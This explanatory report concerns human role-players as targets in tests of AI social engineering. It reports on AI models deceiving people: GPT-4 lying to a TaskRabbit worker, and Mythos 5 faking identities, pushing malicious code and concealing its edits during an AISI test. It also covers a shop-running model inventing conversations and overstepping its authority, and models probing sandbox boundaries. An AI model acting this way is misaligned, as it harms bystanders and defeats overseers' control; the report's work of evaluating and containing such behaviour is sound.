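# Human role-players as targets in tests of AI social engineering

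## What a role-played test is and why evaluators use one

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into disclosing something or taking an action. A caller might pose as a bank clerk to obtain a card number, or a stranger might persuade a programmer to approve harmful code. AI systems can now attempt this on their own, in writing or by voice, and the developers and public bodies that evaluate these systems want to know how often the attempts work. To find out, they can run a role-played test, in which the AI talks to a person playing a part, such as a help-desk worker or a supplier, at a fictional company. If the AI succeeds, it gets a worthless password or a delivery that does not exist.

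*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines social engineering more narrowly, as deceiving people into revealing sensitive information. The wider definition suits AI testing better, because an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) may need a person to do something that doesn't involve revealing information, such as approving a change or opening a file.

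### From first contact to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can persuade an IT help desk to break its rules. The evaluator tells the model, which is the attacker, to get a password reset for an account at a fictitious firm. The model chats with one person, the target, who plays a help-desk worker at the firm. The target's written instructions, called the brief, include a rule against resetting a password without a staff number.

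The attacker opens with a pretext, a false story that makes a request seem legitimate. It writes that it is a sales manager who has been locked out ten minutes before a client meeting. The player asks for the staff number. The attacker has none, so it may mention a colleague's name, complain about the delay, or make a smaller request by asking what other proof of identity the desk accepts. The player responds as the role and the brief suggest. The exchange stops when the player resets the password, ends the chat or reaches a fixed message limit.

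The simplest way to score a test is by the compliance rate, the share of targets who do what the attacker asked. If 9 players out of 30 reset the password, the rate is 30%. But a player who refuses the reset and still explains which documents the desk accepts has still helped the attacker's next attempt. Kumarage and colleagues used a three-level score for this reason, with a middle grade for partial success, since an attacker who has only gained the target's trust may exploit it later. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, sorted conversations into four outcomes: the scam succeeded, the victim detected it, nothing was resolved, or the dialogue broke down. The attacking model reported its own result first, then two trained annotators read every conversation and overruled the model where the transcript contradicted it. That check matters in any test of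 this sort, because the success reports of a model that is good at misleading people are unreliable.

### Five kinds of target

An evaluator who wants a target has five options, and they differ a lot in what they cost and whom they put at risk.

| Target | Realism | Cost | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained role-player: a person prepared, and usually paid, to play a defined part consistently over many exchanges | Human reactions and a steady part, but invented stakes | High: recruitment, training, paid hours | High: the player agreed to the part and holds no real secrets |
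| Role-assigned participant: an ordinary study volunteer with a part, brief instructions and no real training | Human reactions, but a thin grasp of the job | Low per person, so large samples are feasible | High, for the same reasons |
| Deceived volunteer: a participant who acts as themselves and does not know the true purpose or who the other party is | The person's own judgement and habits, though inside a study they chose to join | Moderate: ethical review and a debriefing afterwards | Lower: real feelings and sometimes real personal details |
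| Genuine target, under a covert test to which their organisation has consented | Highest: a real job with real consequences | High: legal work, and an organisation willing to take part | Lowest of the five: the employee never agreed, and real systems are within reach |
| Language model playing a victim | Doubtful: no person takes part | Very low: thousands of conversations | Highest: there is nobody to deceive |

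Most published experiments with human targets fall in the second and third rows. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played a company secretary and took telephone calls from an AI. Other experiments approached volunteers as themselves. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and compromised 11% of them. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) covers an experiment that compared AI and human scammers in the conversational phase of a romance scam. Companies already run covert tests on employees by sending them fake phishing emails to see who clicks. These tests are riskier when an AI agent makes the approach, because the agent can improvise.

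Trained role-players appear to be the least used of the five. No published AI test seems to have used them as targets, though one could have gone unnoticed in the long safety reports that developers release with their models. Most of what we can say about them in this setting is therefore inferred from related designs.

Evaluators have made heavy use of language models as a cheaper alternative to human role-players. Yuan and colleagues generated 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese by pairing eight models with one another, one as scammer and one as victim, for up to ten turns. The scam succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of them. The researchers warn that these rates are not estimates of how well scams work in the real world, and several features of the set-up support that warning. The prompt described the victim only as an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation. More than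 a fifth of the conversations in each language broke down, mostly because of a model's safety training. The researchers also had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to produce scam content from the first turn. Human players can be bored or careless, but they are unlikely to break off a conversation because it involves fraud.

Kumarage and colleagues tried to make simulated victims more lifelike by giving each one a personality trait from the Big Five, a standard scheme in psychology. They produced 1,350 conversations, 900 of them with a malicious attacker who posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency. Agreeable victims gave in more, and so did conscientious ones when the attacker pretended to have authority. The researchers found that these patterns matched earlier studies of people. That check is weaker than it sounds, at least for conscientiousness, because they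 also cite work that links *low* conscientiousness to careless behaviour online, so either result could have matched earlier work. A match in the direction of an effect also doesn't show how many real people would comply.

Developers have run into the same limit. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, a variant trained to help without refusing scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and partly because its targets were simulated.

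Evaluators can also do without a target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft by grading the models' answers against criteria it drew up with law-enforcement experts. This measures how useful the material would be to a fraudster, but testing whether anyone would fall for it requires people.

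### Why not test on real people?

The best-known early case used a real target rather than a role-player. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and carry out tasks in the real world, with researchers performing its steps online. When GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether they were talking to a robot. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. One exchange can't establish a compliance rate, but this one showed that a model could invent a pretext when questioned and that a person at work might accept it. The worker lost little, but had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

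Three years later the lack of agreement was a much bigger problem. In July 2026 AISI was running a cyber evaluation in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, to see the most that the models could do. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five.

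The worst sequence was full social engineering. According to the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent searched the public internet for terms from its task, found an open-source software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a malicious change to the project's code. To get the change accepted, it researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities, one of which posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

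The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the people who stopped it were mostly outsiders to the test. A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July when AISI's own security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

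AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had by then tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI was resuming most of its testing that week.

The incident did not measure persuasive skill, and some experts thought it revealed more about the test than about the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remarked in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, pointing to the human decisions behind the set-up. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. These points are fair, and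 they strengthen the case for role-players, because a test of social engineering is even more permissive, since its whole purpose is to have the model deceive somebody. If agents will pick out strangers to deceive when nobody has asked them to, an evaluator who does ask has to decide beforehand who the target will be and make sure that person has agreed. Simulated victims would protect strangers equally well, but evaluators have a reason to pay for human players. Anthropic's inconclusive result shows that a score against simulated people does not settle whether a model could deceive real ones.

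### Keeping the AI inside the exchange

Even when evaluators hire players, an AI may target other people, and the follow-up to the July incident shows that instructions can fail to prevent this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, to which they had added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, the model kept attacking in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. As the researchers note, an operator would normally put such an instruction in the main prompt, where it might be more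 effective. Even so, a failure rate near 12% is far too high when bystanders are at risk.

Mythos 5 also often justified its attack by asserting that the maintainer was simulated, based on weak evidence such as a settings file in the project for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers use. In a role-played test, the model would be right to believe that everyone is playing a part, so if the channel leaked, it would already have a reason to treat a real person outside the test as another role-player.

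So the barrier has to be technical. AISI (2026) says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown procedures that operators have tested. The natural design for a conversation with players is a relay. The AI writes into a closed channel, and software that it cannot alter delivers each message only to the assigned player. The AI has no email account or telephone line of its own. A person watches the exchange live and can cut it off.

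The July incident suggests some less obvious precautions. The invented companies and employees in a role-played test should not match real ones, because the agent focused on a real project that resembled its task. Players should work on isolated machines and never use their own passwords or personal details, because the agent sent files to people. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, which is a reason to wipe the environment between runs. Evaluators should check that the task can be done by the intended route, since AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions.

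Even a closed environment needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company moved its research models into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundary. The attacking models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A text relay to a handful of players has much less to secure than a training system, provided that the attacker has no other tools.

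That condition makes the test somewhat less realistic. A human fraudster would look up the company before calling, but an AI confined to a chat window cannot. Evaluators can restore some of that realism by building a small closed website with staff pages and profiles for the AI to search, but somebody has to write all of it and keep it consistent with what the players know.

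## The parts people play: help-desk staff, suppliers, recruits and victims

An evaluator has to build more of that invented world for some targets than for others. An AI that needs a person's help will probably approach someone who controls access, sells things, runs errands for pay, or has money of their own. These people have different reasons to refuse, and a role-player takes on only some of those reasons.

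| Part | What the AI is after | Success | Partial success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help-desk worker | A new password, or a change to the phone or email address that receives login codes | The worker makes the change without the required proof of identity | The worker refuses, but reveals which proof the desk accepts |
| Supplier | Goods, credit or restricted materials | The supplier ships the order | The supplier opens an account or quotes a price before checking the buyer |
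| Recruit | An errand, such as a delivery, a phone call or an account in the recruit's name | The recruit does it | The recruit agrees, but does nothing |
| Victim | Money, card numbers or personal details | The victim hands them over | The victim keeps talking and begins to trust the attacker |

### Help-desk staff

A real help-desk worker has to verify callers and also get them working again, and the two duties conflict. Kutscher, of the security company Mandiant, says in The Register's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in* that a help desk "by default, tries to help". Doppel's *Defending the Help Desk* (2026) describes the pressure on these workers to resolve problems quickly and keep customers satisfied. Doppel sells protection against fraudulent calls, so it has a motive to stress the danger, but its point about incentives is hardly controversial.

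Criminals take advantage of this. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes researchers on one group, active since at least early 2022, whose members pose as employees and ask help desks for new passwords and changes to multi-factor authentication (the second step of a login).

A player can carry out an identity check as well as an employee can. But when a player insists on the check, no queue builds up and no sales director complains to a manager, which should make players stricter than real staff. Players also won't face an inquiry or lose a job if they reset the wrong account, which should make them laxer. Real help desks handle many honest requests between attacks, and a worker who treated every forgotten staff number as fraud wouldn't keep the job for long. If every caller in a test is an attacker, the player will soon learn to refuse. Evaluators can fix this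 by mixing in honest callers, though this means paying players for more hours.

Companies already hire testers to deceive their own help desks. Stephanie Carruthers, who works on such tests at IBM, told Kosinski in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that her team has succeeded every time it tried to get a client's help desk to reset a password. The compliance rate per call may still be below 100%, because a test can include many calls and needs only one to work.

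Other testers have added AI voices. Alobera, López and Lasa, in *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, describe calls that the security company NCC Group made for its clients. During the calls, software converted a consultant's voice into that of someone at the client company. Staff reset passwords and changed email addresses for the caller. The paper gives no number of calls or failures, and it describes the people who complied only as having key operational responsibility, so it is unclear whether they worked on help desks. A human specialist prepared the pretexts and did the talking, so the results are evidence of how convincing a cloned voice is, but little evidence of whether an AI could manage the conversation.

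*Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024) describes an exercise from late 2023 in which Mandiant's testers called a client's employees, with the client's consent, using the cloned voice of a member of its security team. The first person they reached was a security administrator, who answered "Hey boss, what's up?" The caller described a fault in the company's remote-access software, which was plausible because the software's provider had just had a worldwide outage. The administrator clicked past two security warnings and ran a malicious file. A role-player at a fictional company could not have reacted in this way. A brief can give the manager's name, but the player has never worked for the manager and won't recognise the voice.

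In TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, the tester Rob Shapland took the opposite role and impersonated a member of the IT team. A senior leader with 15 years at the company approved a login that Shapland had started. Again, a person held the conversation through a cloned voice.

In published exercises, no AI seems to have conducted a whole call to a real or role-played help desk by itself. The closest exercise is in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, where participants played a company secretary, whose job also involves deciding what to tell strangers.

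### Suppliers

A supplier's staff usually gain by saying yes. A salesperson with a target to meet will welcome a large order from a new customer. The company's customer screening and the legal consequences of selling to the wrong customer restrain them, but how much depends on the product and the law.

For *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, posed as buyers and bought sensitive items with military uses from American companies. The sellers had not necessarily broken any rule. Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009) reports that the law did not require them to run background checks on domestic buyers, and that they asked the investigators only to sign forms promising lawful use. An evaluator who wrote a seller's brief from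 common sense might well have included a background check, and role-players following it would have refused orders that the real companies filled.

A legal requirement doesn't guarantee a refusal either. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators bought radioactive material from two American vendors, in a quantity that only licence holders may possess. The investigators refused the shipments on delivery, so the material was safely returned. The public summary omits the number of vendors approached, so readers can't calculate a compliance rate from it.

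The number of attempts is known for an earlier GAO test, although that test was mainly aimed at the licensing system. White (2016), a health physicist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies being tested, reports that GAO's invented company tried three times to get a licence and succeeded once. Three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

All of these targets thought they were dealing with a real company. The vendors stood to profit from a sale, but could be held responsible if it went wrong. Role-players at an invented firm earn no commission and can't be prosecuted, so they lack a vendor's main reasons for accepting or refusing an order. These missing incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because commission probably matters more than liability to a seller of office chairs, while liability should matter more to a seller of radioactive sources.

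In the best-documented case of people standing in for an AI's suppliers, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in early 2025. The experiment, called Project Vend, was a partnership with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, and had nothing to do with deceiving suppliers. The model searched the real web for products and had an email tool for contacting wholesalers. The tool couldn't send real email, so Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and nobody made this apparent to the model.

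The model quickly found sellers of unusual items, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it sold goods below cost, gave some away and lost money. Anthropic was testing how well the model ran a shop, and did not report how hard it bargained with its wholesalers or whether they ever turned it down. The stand-ins' job was to keep the shop supplied, so they presumably had little reason to question the buyer or withhold credit.

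Project Vend is still useful as a trial run for a relay in which people answer an AI's messages under another name. The model made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, the model threatened to look for another restocking service. Players who deal with an AI over many exchanges will need a rule for what to do when it refers to a conversation that never took place. The model also discovered details that contradicted its instructions, such as that its messages travelled over the workplace chat program Slack instead of by email. A model that discovers such details may work out that its supplier is a stand-in and could then change its behaviour.

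The second phase gave the model better tools, including a web browser for comparing suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the model still had no way to pay, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. This is a sensible precaution for any test in which an AI can find real sellers. No published test appears to have had an AI try to deceive a supplier, whether real or played by someone else.

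### Recruits

The TaskRabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 was a recruit with no reason to think the job was wrong. Such a recruit weighs the pay against the trouble. Someone who suspects a crime also considers their conscience and the risk of getting caught. These are two different parts, and a test of one reveals little about the other.

The innocent kind of recruitment has become easy. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 posts publicly visible on one day that month. The median pay was $25. Channels meant for software accounted for 99 of the posts, but people can use those channels too, so this is not a count of AI employers. Workers could not tell whether an AI had posted a job, because the site labelled 300 of the posts as coming from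 a human.

Some of the jobs were plainly dubious. One poster offered $60 an hour for a software engineer to impersonate somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings. Another offered $60 for help with one-time passcodes, the temporary codes that protect logins, and 79 people applied. Applicants would not necessarily have done the job, since some may not have read the post closely and others may have planned to ask questions first. A test that stopped when the recruit said yes would also fail to show whether the recruit would do the work.

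Other posts gave workers little reason for suspicion. Seven asked people to phone an organisation, identified as a public library, and report the results to an automated system. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that an attacker could use the same arrangement to have workers call a company under a pretext and extract information while believing they were doing harmless research. In that case the AI recruits one person to deceive another, and a role-played test would need players for both parts.

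A real recruit also has to judge whether an anonymous employer will pay. To see how the site worked, one of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing either. Role-players whom the evaluator pays by the hour don't have this worry, and may accept errands that a real worker would dismiss as a waste of time.

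AI agents have also hired people openly. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop on a three-year lease, and that Luna hired the staff. According to Fortune (2026), the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. The workers had accepted lawful jobs with a human-run company, so their hiring is not evidence that an agent could talk them into something harmful.

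A smaller episode in Anthropic's shop is closer to the unplanned recruitment that worries evaluators. After an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, the model asked that employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. The model backed off when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Nobody had told the model to recruit staff, so the episode is useful evidence of what an AI might try. It is much weaker evidence of what people would accept, because the employee already had a job and many of the staff were testing the model for fun.

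None of these cases was a role-played test, and such a test may well never have included a recruit. An evaluator could come close to the situation of an innocent recruit by paying a player properly for a real but harmless errand. A guilty recruit is much harder to play, because a player who agrees to carry a suspicious parcel knows that it contains nothing illegal and that no police officer is waiting at the other end. A player who refuses on moral grounds is guessing how the character would feel.

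### Victims

Victims of fraud risk their own money, and they usually believe they have something to gain or protect. In a short scam, such as a call from somebody posing as their bank, they may think their savings will vanish unless they act at once. A player's savings are invented, so the player has no reason to panic and nothing to lose by reading out the card number. As with suppliers, the part lacks some of the real pressures both to comply and to refuse, so it's hard to predict whether players would comply more or less often than real victims.

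Kumarage and colleagues used language models as victims, but their way of defining each attack would transfer easily to human players. For each conversation, they chose a false role for the attacker and a piece of information to extract, which could be personal details, financial details or intellectual property such as a patent. An evaluator could give a human player a matching fact to protect and then score the result from the transcript. This works best for information, because a fictional patent can be as secret within the exercise as a real one, while fictional money can't be spent.

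Other research has used people without making them targets. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) listened to 16 recorded clips of scam calls and did worse than chance at judging whether each voice was human or AI-generated. This suggests that people wouldn't necessarily recognise an AI caller by its voice. But they may refuse to share a card number even if they think the caller is human, and they may comply even if they recognise the voice as synthetic, since many legitimate companies use synthetic voices.

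In long scams, the scammer does most of the work before asking for money. Suppose a brief tells the player that her character has been writing to a man called Daniel for six weeks and has fallen in love with him. The player can act as if she has, but she hasn't told Daniel about her divorce, looked forward to his messages, or defended him to a sceptical sister. When he asks for £2,000 to pay a hospital bill, she has to decide what a woman in love would do. Her decision will depend largely on what sort of person she thinks falls for scams, so she'll pay if she thinks victims are gullible.

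Evaluators could have the player and the AI talk for the full six weeks, but that would be expensive. A player who really grew attached to Daniel would represent a real victim more accurately, but would also have something real to lose when the test ended. That would weaken the main argument for using players, which is that nobody gets hurt. The romance-scam experiment that WIRED covered avoided scripted affection by having volunteers take part as themselves.

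### Which parts can a brief reproduce?

The help-desk worker is the easiest of the four to play faithfully, because a written procedure already governs much of the job. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests AI voice agents as telephone staff, shows how precisely an evaluator can specify and grade such work. In several of its scenarios, callers try to get past identity checks. The eleven agents passed all 33 calls in one scenario where the caller tried to bypass the checks directly, and 32 of 33 in another where the caller applied pressure. They were much worse at keeping information confidential, passing 11 of 33 calls when the caller repeatedly failed verification and 13 of 33 when the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong.

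Human players could work from the same kind of scenario, and graders could mark them against the same criteria. The procedure specifies what the worker should have done, so nobody has to judge whether the player was convincing. But it doesn't recreate the temptation to make an exception. Evaluators can create some of that temptation with a visible queue and a time limit for each call, but they can't give players years of experience with irritated executives.

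A brief can set out the supplier's credit limits, licence checks and order forms as easily as identity checks, provided that the evaluator copies them from real firms and not from an ideal of good practice, but it can't give the player a salesperson's wish to close the deal. One way around this is to leave the salesperson out and cast the player as the employee who screens new customers, whose job is mostly procedure. The test would then show whether the AI can get through the screening, but it would miss the cases in which a keen salesperson lets the order bypass it.

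Whether a recruit or victim complies depends mostly on private factors, so giving the player a procedure helps little. However, a player who is really paid to run an innocent errand hardly has to act. The victim of a five-minute call from a fake bank is also easier to play than the victim of a romance scam, because the player needs only a name, an account and some idea of how worried to be. A brief cannot make a player fear arrest or feel an attachment formed over weeks, so a test that depends on either will mainly record how the player imagines such a person would behave.

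## The brief, the script and the training of players

How a player responds depends heavily on the brief, even for a part as procedural as the help-desk worker's. Researchers in Lisbon had an AI call people who were playing a company secretary. With the same AI throughout, the share who gave away a secret fell from 77% to 33% as the warnings in the players' instructions became stronger. To get a score they can interpret, evaluators have to write the brief at least as carefully as they set up the attack.

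### What a brief has to settle

Employees know their jobs, including what they can look up, what they may do without asking, and how suspicious their colleagues expect them to be. Players have to learn all of this from a page or two of instructions. A brief for the help-desk worker would need to cover at least six points.

| Point | Example | Risk if the evaluator omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | You are Priya, eight months into the job, working the evening shift | Each player invents a different person |
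| Information held | You can see the staff directory and a log of earlier requests | Players make up facts, which may contradict the fictional company's website |
| Authority | You can reset passwords, but only a supervisor can change the phone number on an account | Players refuse because they are unsure of their powers, and the refusal looks like resistance to the AI |
| Checking procedure | The desk asks for a staff number and calls back on the number in the directory | Players borrow a procedure from their own workplace, or have none |
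| Wariness | About one caller in a hundred is not who they claim to be | Players guess, and being in a study may affect the guess |
| Ending | Finish when you have reset the password, refused twice or talked for ten minutes | Some players hang up early, and others give in just to end the call |

A help-desk player's script needs to separate what the player volunteers from what they reveal only when asked. Merdas, Abu Assab and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recognition, Safe Triage, and Pharmacovigilance Reporting Readiness*, divided their scripts this way when they sent people posing as patients into 384 pharmacies in Jordan to see whether pharmacists would recognise a dangerous reaction to a medicine. The visitors volunteered some details at the start and carried a photograph of the medicine's packaging and a written list of what they took, so that they could give the product and dose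 if asked. Similarly, a help-desk player may say what other proof of identity the desk accepts if the AI asks, but a player who volunteers this gives the AI information it should have had to ask for.

The researchers tested the scripts in 18 pilot visits, and afterwards gave one of the "patients" his blood-sugar reading in writing so that he would not misremember it. To end a visit, the visitors had a standard sentence for putting off a purchase. If a pharmacist tried to call an ambulance, they said their family had already arranged transport, and if the pharmacist called anyway, they had to reveal the study before an ambulance set out.

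*The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) includes a professional standard that people who play patients be told beforehand when and how they can stop a simulation they consider harmful. Players in an AI test need a similar way to stop, for instance if the AI asks for their real bank details or becomes threatening.

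Wariness is the hardest of the six points to settle because few workplaces write down how wary their staff should be. Players who are told nothing about fraud have to guess, while those told to "watch out for fraudsters" have a fresher warning in mind than most employees usually do. The brief can instead give players the facts that would shape a real worker's caution, such as how many people call in a day and what happened the last time a colleague reset the wrong account.

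Some parts need very little briefing. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), researchers asked 12 people in Munich to pretend that their name was Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Smith, but otherwise to be themselves. The participants then went through 25 messages and calls and said whether they would respond to each. This approach suits the part of a fraud victim because players can rely on their own caution instead of imagining someone else's. It would not work for the part of a help-desk worker or a supplier, since most people have no experience of those jobs. The study was also very small, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do on a live call.

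### Script, rule or free improvisation

Evaluators also have to decide how much of the player's behaviour to fix in advance. Lewis and colleagues describe a continuum in medical training, from important exams, where players behave in a highly repeatable way so that every candidate gets an equal chance, to teaching, where they can respond more flexibly to each student.

Abshire, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring*, describe a trial in which the role-play was closely scripted. Three actors took turns playing the daughter of a critically ill man. The trial tested whether intensive-care doctors were more likely to discuss comfort-focused care if they had first written down a prognosis. The researchers drafted replies to 20 questions and remarks they expected from doctors, and any departure from the script counted as an error. The daughter was passive and never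 challenged what she heard. If the doctor disclosed that her father was sick enough to die, the actor showed surprise and emotion, then asked a single question about what was most likely to happen.

That script suited the trial because the researchers were studying the doctors. They compared reducing the actors' errors to calibrating laboratory equipment. In a test of social engineering, the player's decision is the result, so scripting it would leave the evaluator nothing to measure. A full script would also soon fail to cover the conversation, because an AI might invent a merger or a court order within a few messages, whereas a doctor's remarks at a family meeting are fairly predictable.

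A decision rule is less restrictive. The player can say anything, but yields only if the caller supplies something specific. Every player then treats the same approach in the same way, which makes it easy to compare models and grade the transcripts. The drawback is that the evaluator largely determines the score in advance by choosing the rule and what information the AI can find. Suppose players may reset a password only for a caller who gives a valid staff number. If the AI has no way to find one, every model will score 0%, including a model that could have talked most real workers into an exception. If staff numbers appear on the fictional company's website, any model that looks there will score close to 100%, even if it has no persuasive skill.

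Such a test can still be useful for showing whether the AI can work out what the player needs to hear and then obtain it, since real attackers do a lot of this kind of research. But an evaluator who reported the result as a measure of persuasion would mislead readers, because the test measures the AI's ability to find things out. A looser rule, such as "yield if the caller gives a convincing reason", doesn't solve the problem, because the player then has to judge what is convincing and the runs are no longer comparable.

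With free improvisation, players decide as they think the character would. This avoids fixing the decision beforehand, but makes it depend on each player's idea of how help-desk workers or fraud victims behave. These ideas may differ widely, so the evaluator needs many players to average out the differences. If most players share the same wrong idea, averaging won't correct it.

Most tests should probably fix everything except the decision. All players get the same facts, powers and checking procedure, and then choose whether to follow the procedure. The wording of the brief can influence that choice, even when the help desk it describes is the same. "The company requires a staff number" describes a policy, and employees sometimes bend policies. "Do not reset a password without a staff number" is close to a decision rule. It sounds like an order from the evaluator, so a player who resets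 the password anyway may feel that they have done the study wrong.

### The Lisbon vishing experiment

The Lisbon researchers left the decision to the players and varied the warnings. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) published the experiment as *Sounds Vishy*. An earlier version was titled *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. Their system, ViKing, combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice to hold whole telephone conversations without human help.

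In one study, researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked them to play the secretary of a fictional firm, Innovatech Solutions. Their preparation consisted of written instructions and a short video. During the calls they had a page of company information in front of them. Some of it was public, such as the address, opening hours and annual revenue. The rest was sensitive, and included the chief executive's direct number and the secretary's password and social security number.

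ViKing called each participant three times, for up to ten minutes a call. Two of the callers, a courier and a company interested in a partnership, asked only for public information. The other was malicious and posed as an IT specialist who wanted the password for a security update, a human-resources employee checking social security numbers, or another firm's chief executive who urgently needed to reach Innovatech's. Participants didn't know that the callers were AI or what their real aim was. The researchers read the transcript of every malicious call and counted the call as a success if the transcript contained the secret.

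The brief had four versions, with 60 participants for each. The 95% confidence intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

| Warning in the brief | Disclosed the secret | 95% interval | Refused outright | Put the caller off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1: play a secretary and be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) | 65–86% | 6 | 6 |
| Level 2: secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | 46–70% | 5 | 16 |
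| Level 3: examples of sensitive information added | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27–51% | 25 | 11 |
| Level 4: a video added, with the news that telephone attackers had targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23–46% | 25 | 15 |
| All participants | 124 of 240 (52%) | 45–58% | 61 | 48 |

Disclosure fell by about 43 percentage points between the weakest warning and the strongest. The 95% interval is roughly 26 to 57 points, so the effect is large even at the low end. An evaluator who tested this AI with only the first brief could accurately have reported that it deceived three-quarters of its targets, while one who used only the fourth could have reported one-third. A compliance rate from role-players therefore means very little unless the evaluator publishes the brief with it.

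The way people refused also changed. The 48 who put the caller off typically said they weren't authorised to help and suggested a colleague or the company's general email address. ViKing then hung up, but a more persistent attacker might have tried the colleague, so not all of these calls were firm failures. At level 2, where the brief contained only a general principle, many more people put the caller off, but hardly anyone refused outright. Outright refusals rose from 5 to 25 at level 3, when the brief listed examples of sensitive information. In the remaining seven failures, three participants gave false information and four ran into a software fault.

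The list at level 3 included direct phone numbers, social security numbers and passwords, the same secrets the malicious callers were trying to get, so it came close to a decision rule. The effect was clearest for the chief executive's phone number, which 17 of 20 participants gave away at level 2 and 8 of 20 at level 3. The password was given away by 8 participants at level 2 and 7 at level 3. People may have known without a list that a password is secret, but not have thought of the chief executive's number as secret. With 20 people in each group, this explanation is tentative, and the password figures may be a little low because ViKing tended to interrupt people who were spelling one out.

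One participant, who worked for an IT company, said their real employer never gives out the chief executive's direct number. They had still given ViKing the number in the role-play, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." Perhaps they didn't know whether their employer's sensible rule applied to their role. A clear checking procedure in the brief would have resolved this.

Stronger warnings also made some participants less helpful to harmless callers. In the later groups, some refused to give these callers even public financial information, or sent them to another employee. An evaluator who counts only the malicious calls would record these players as more secure and miss that they were also less helpful.

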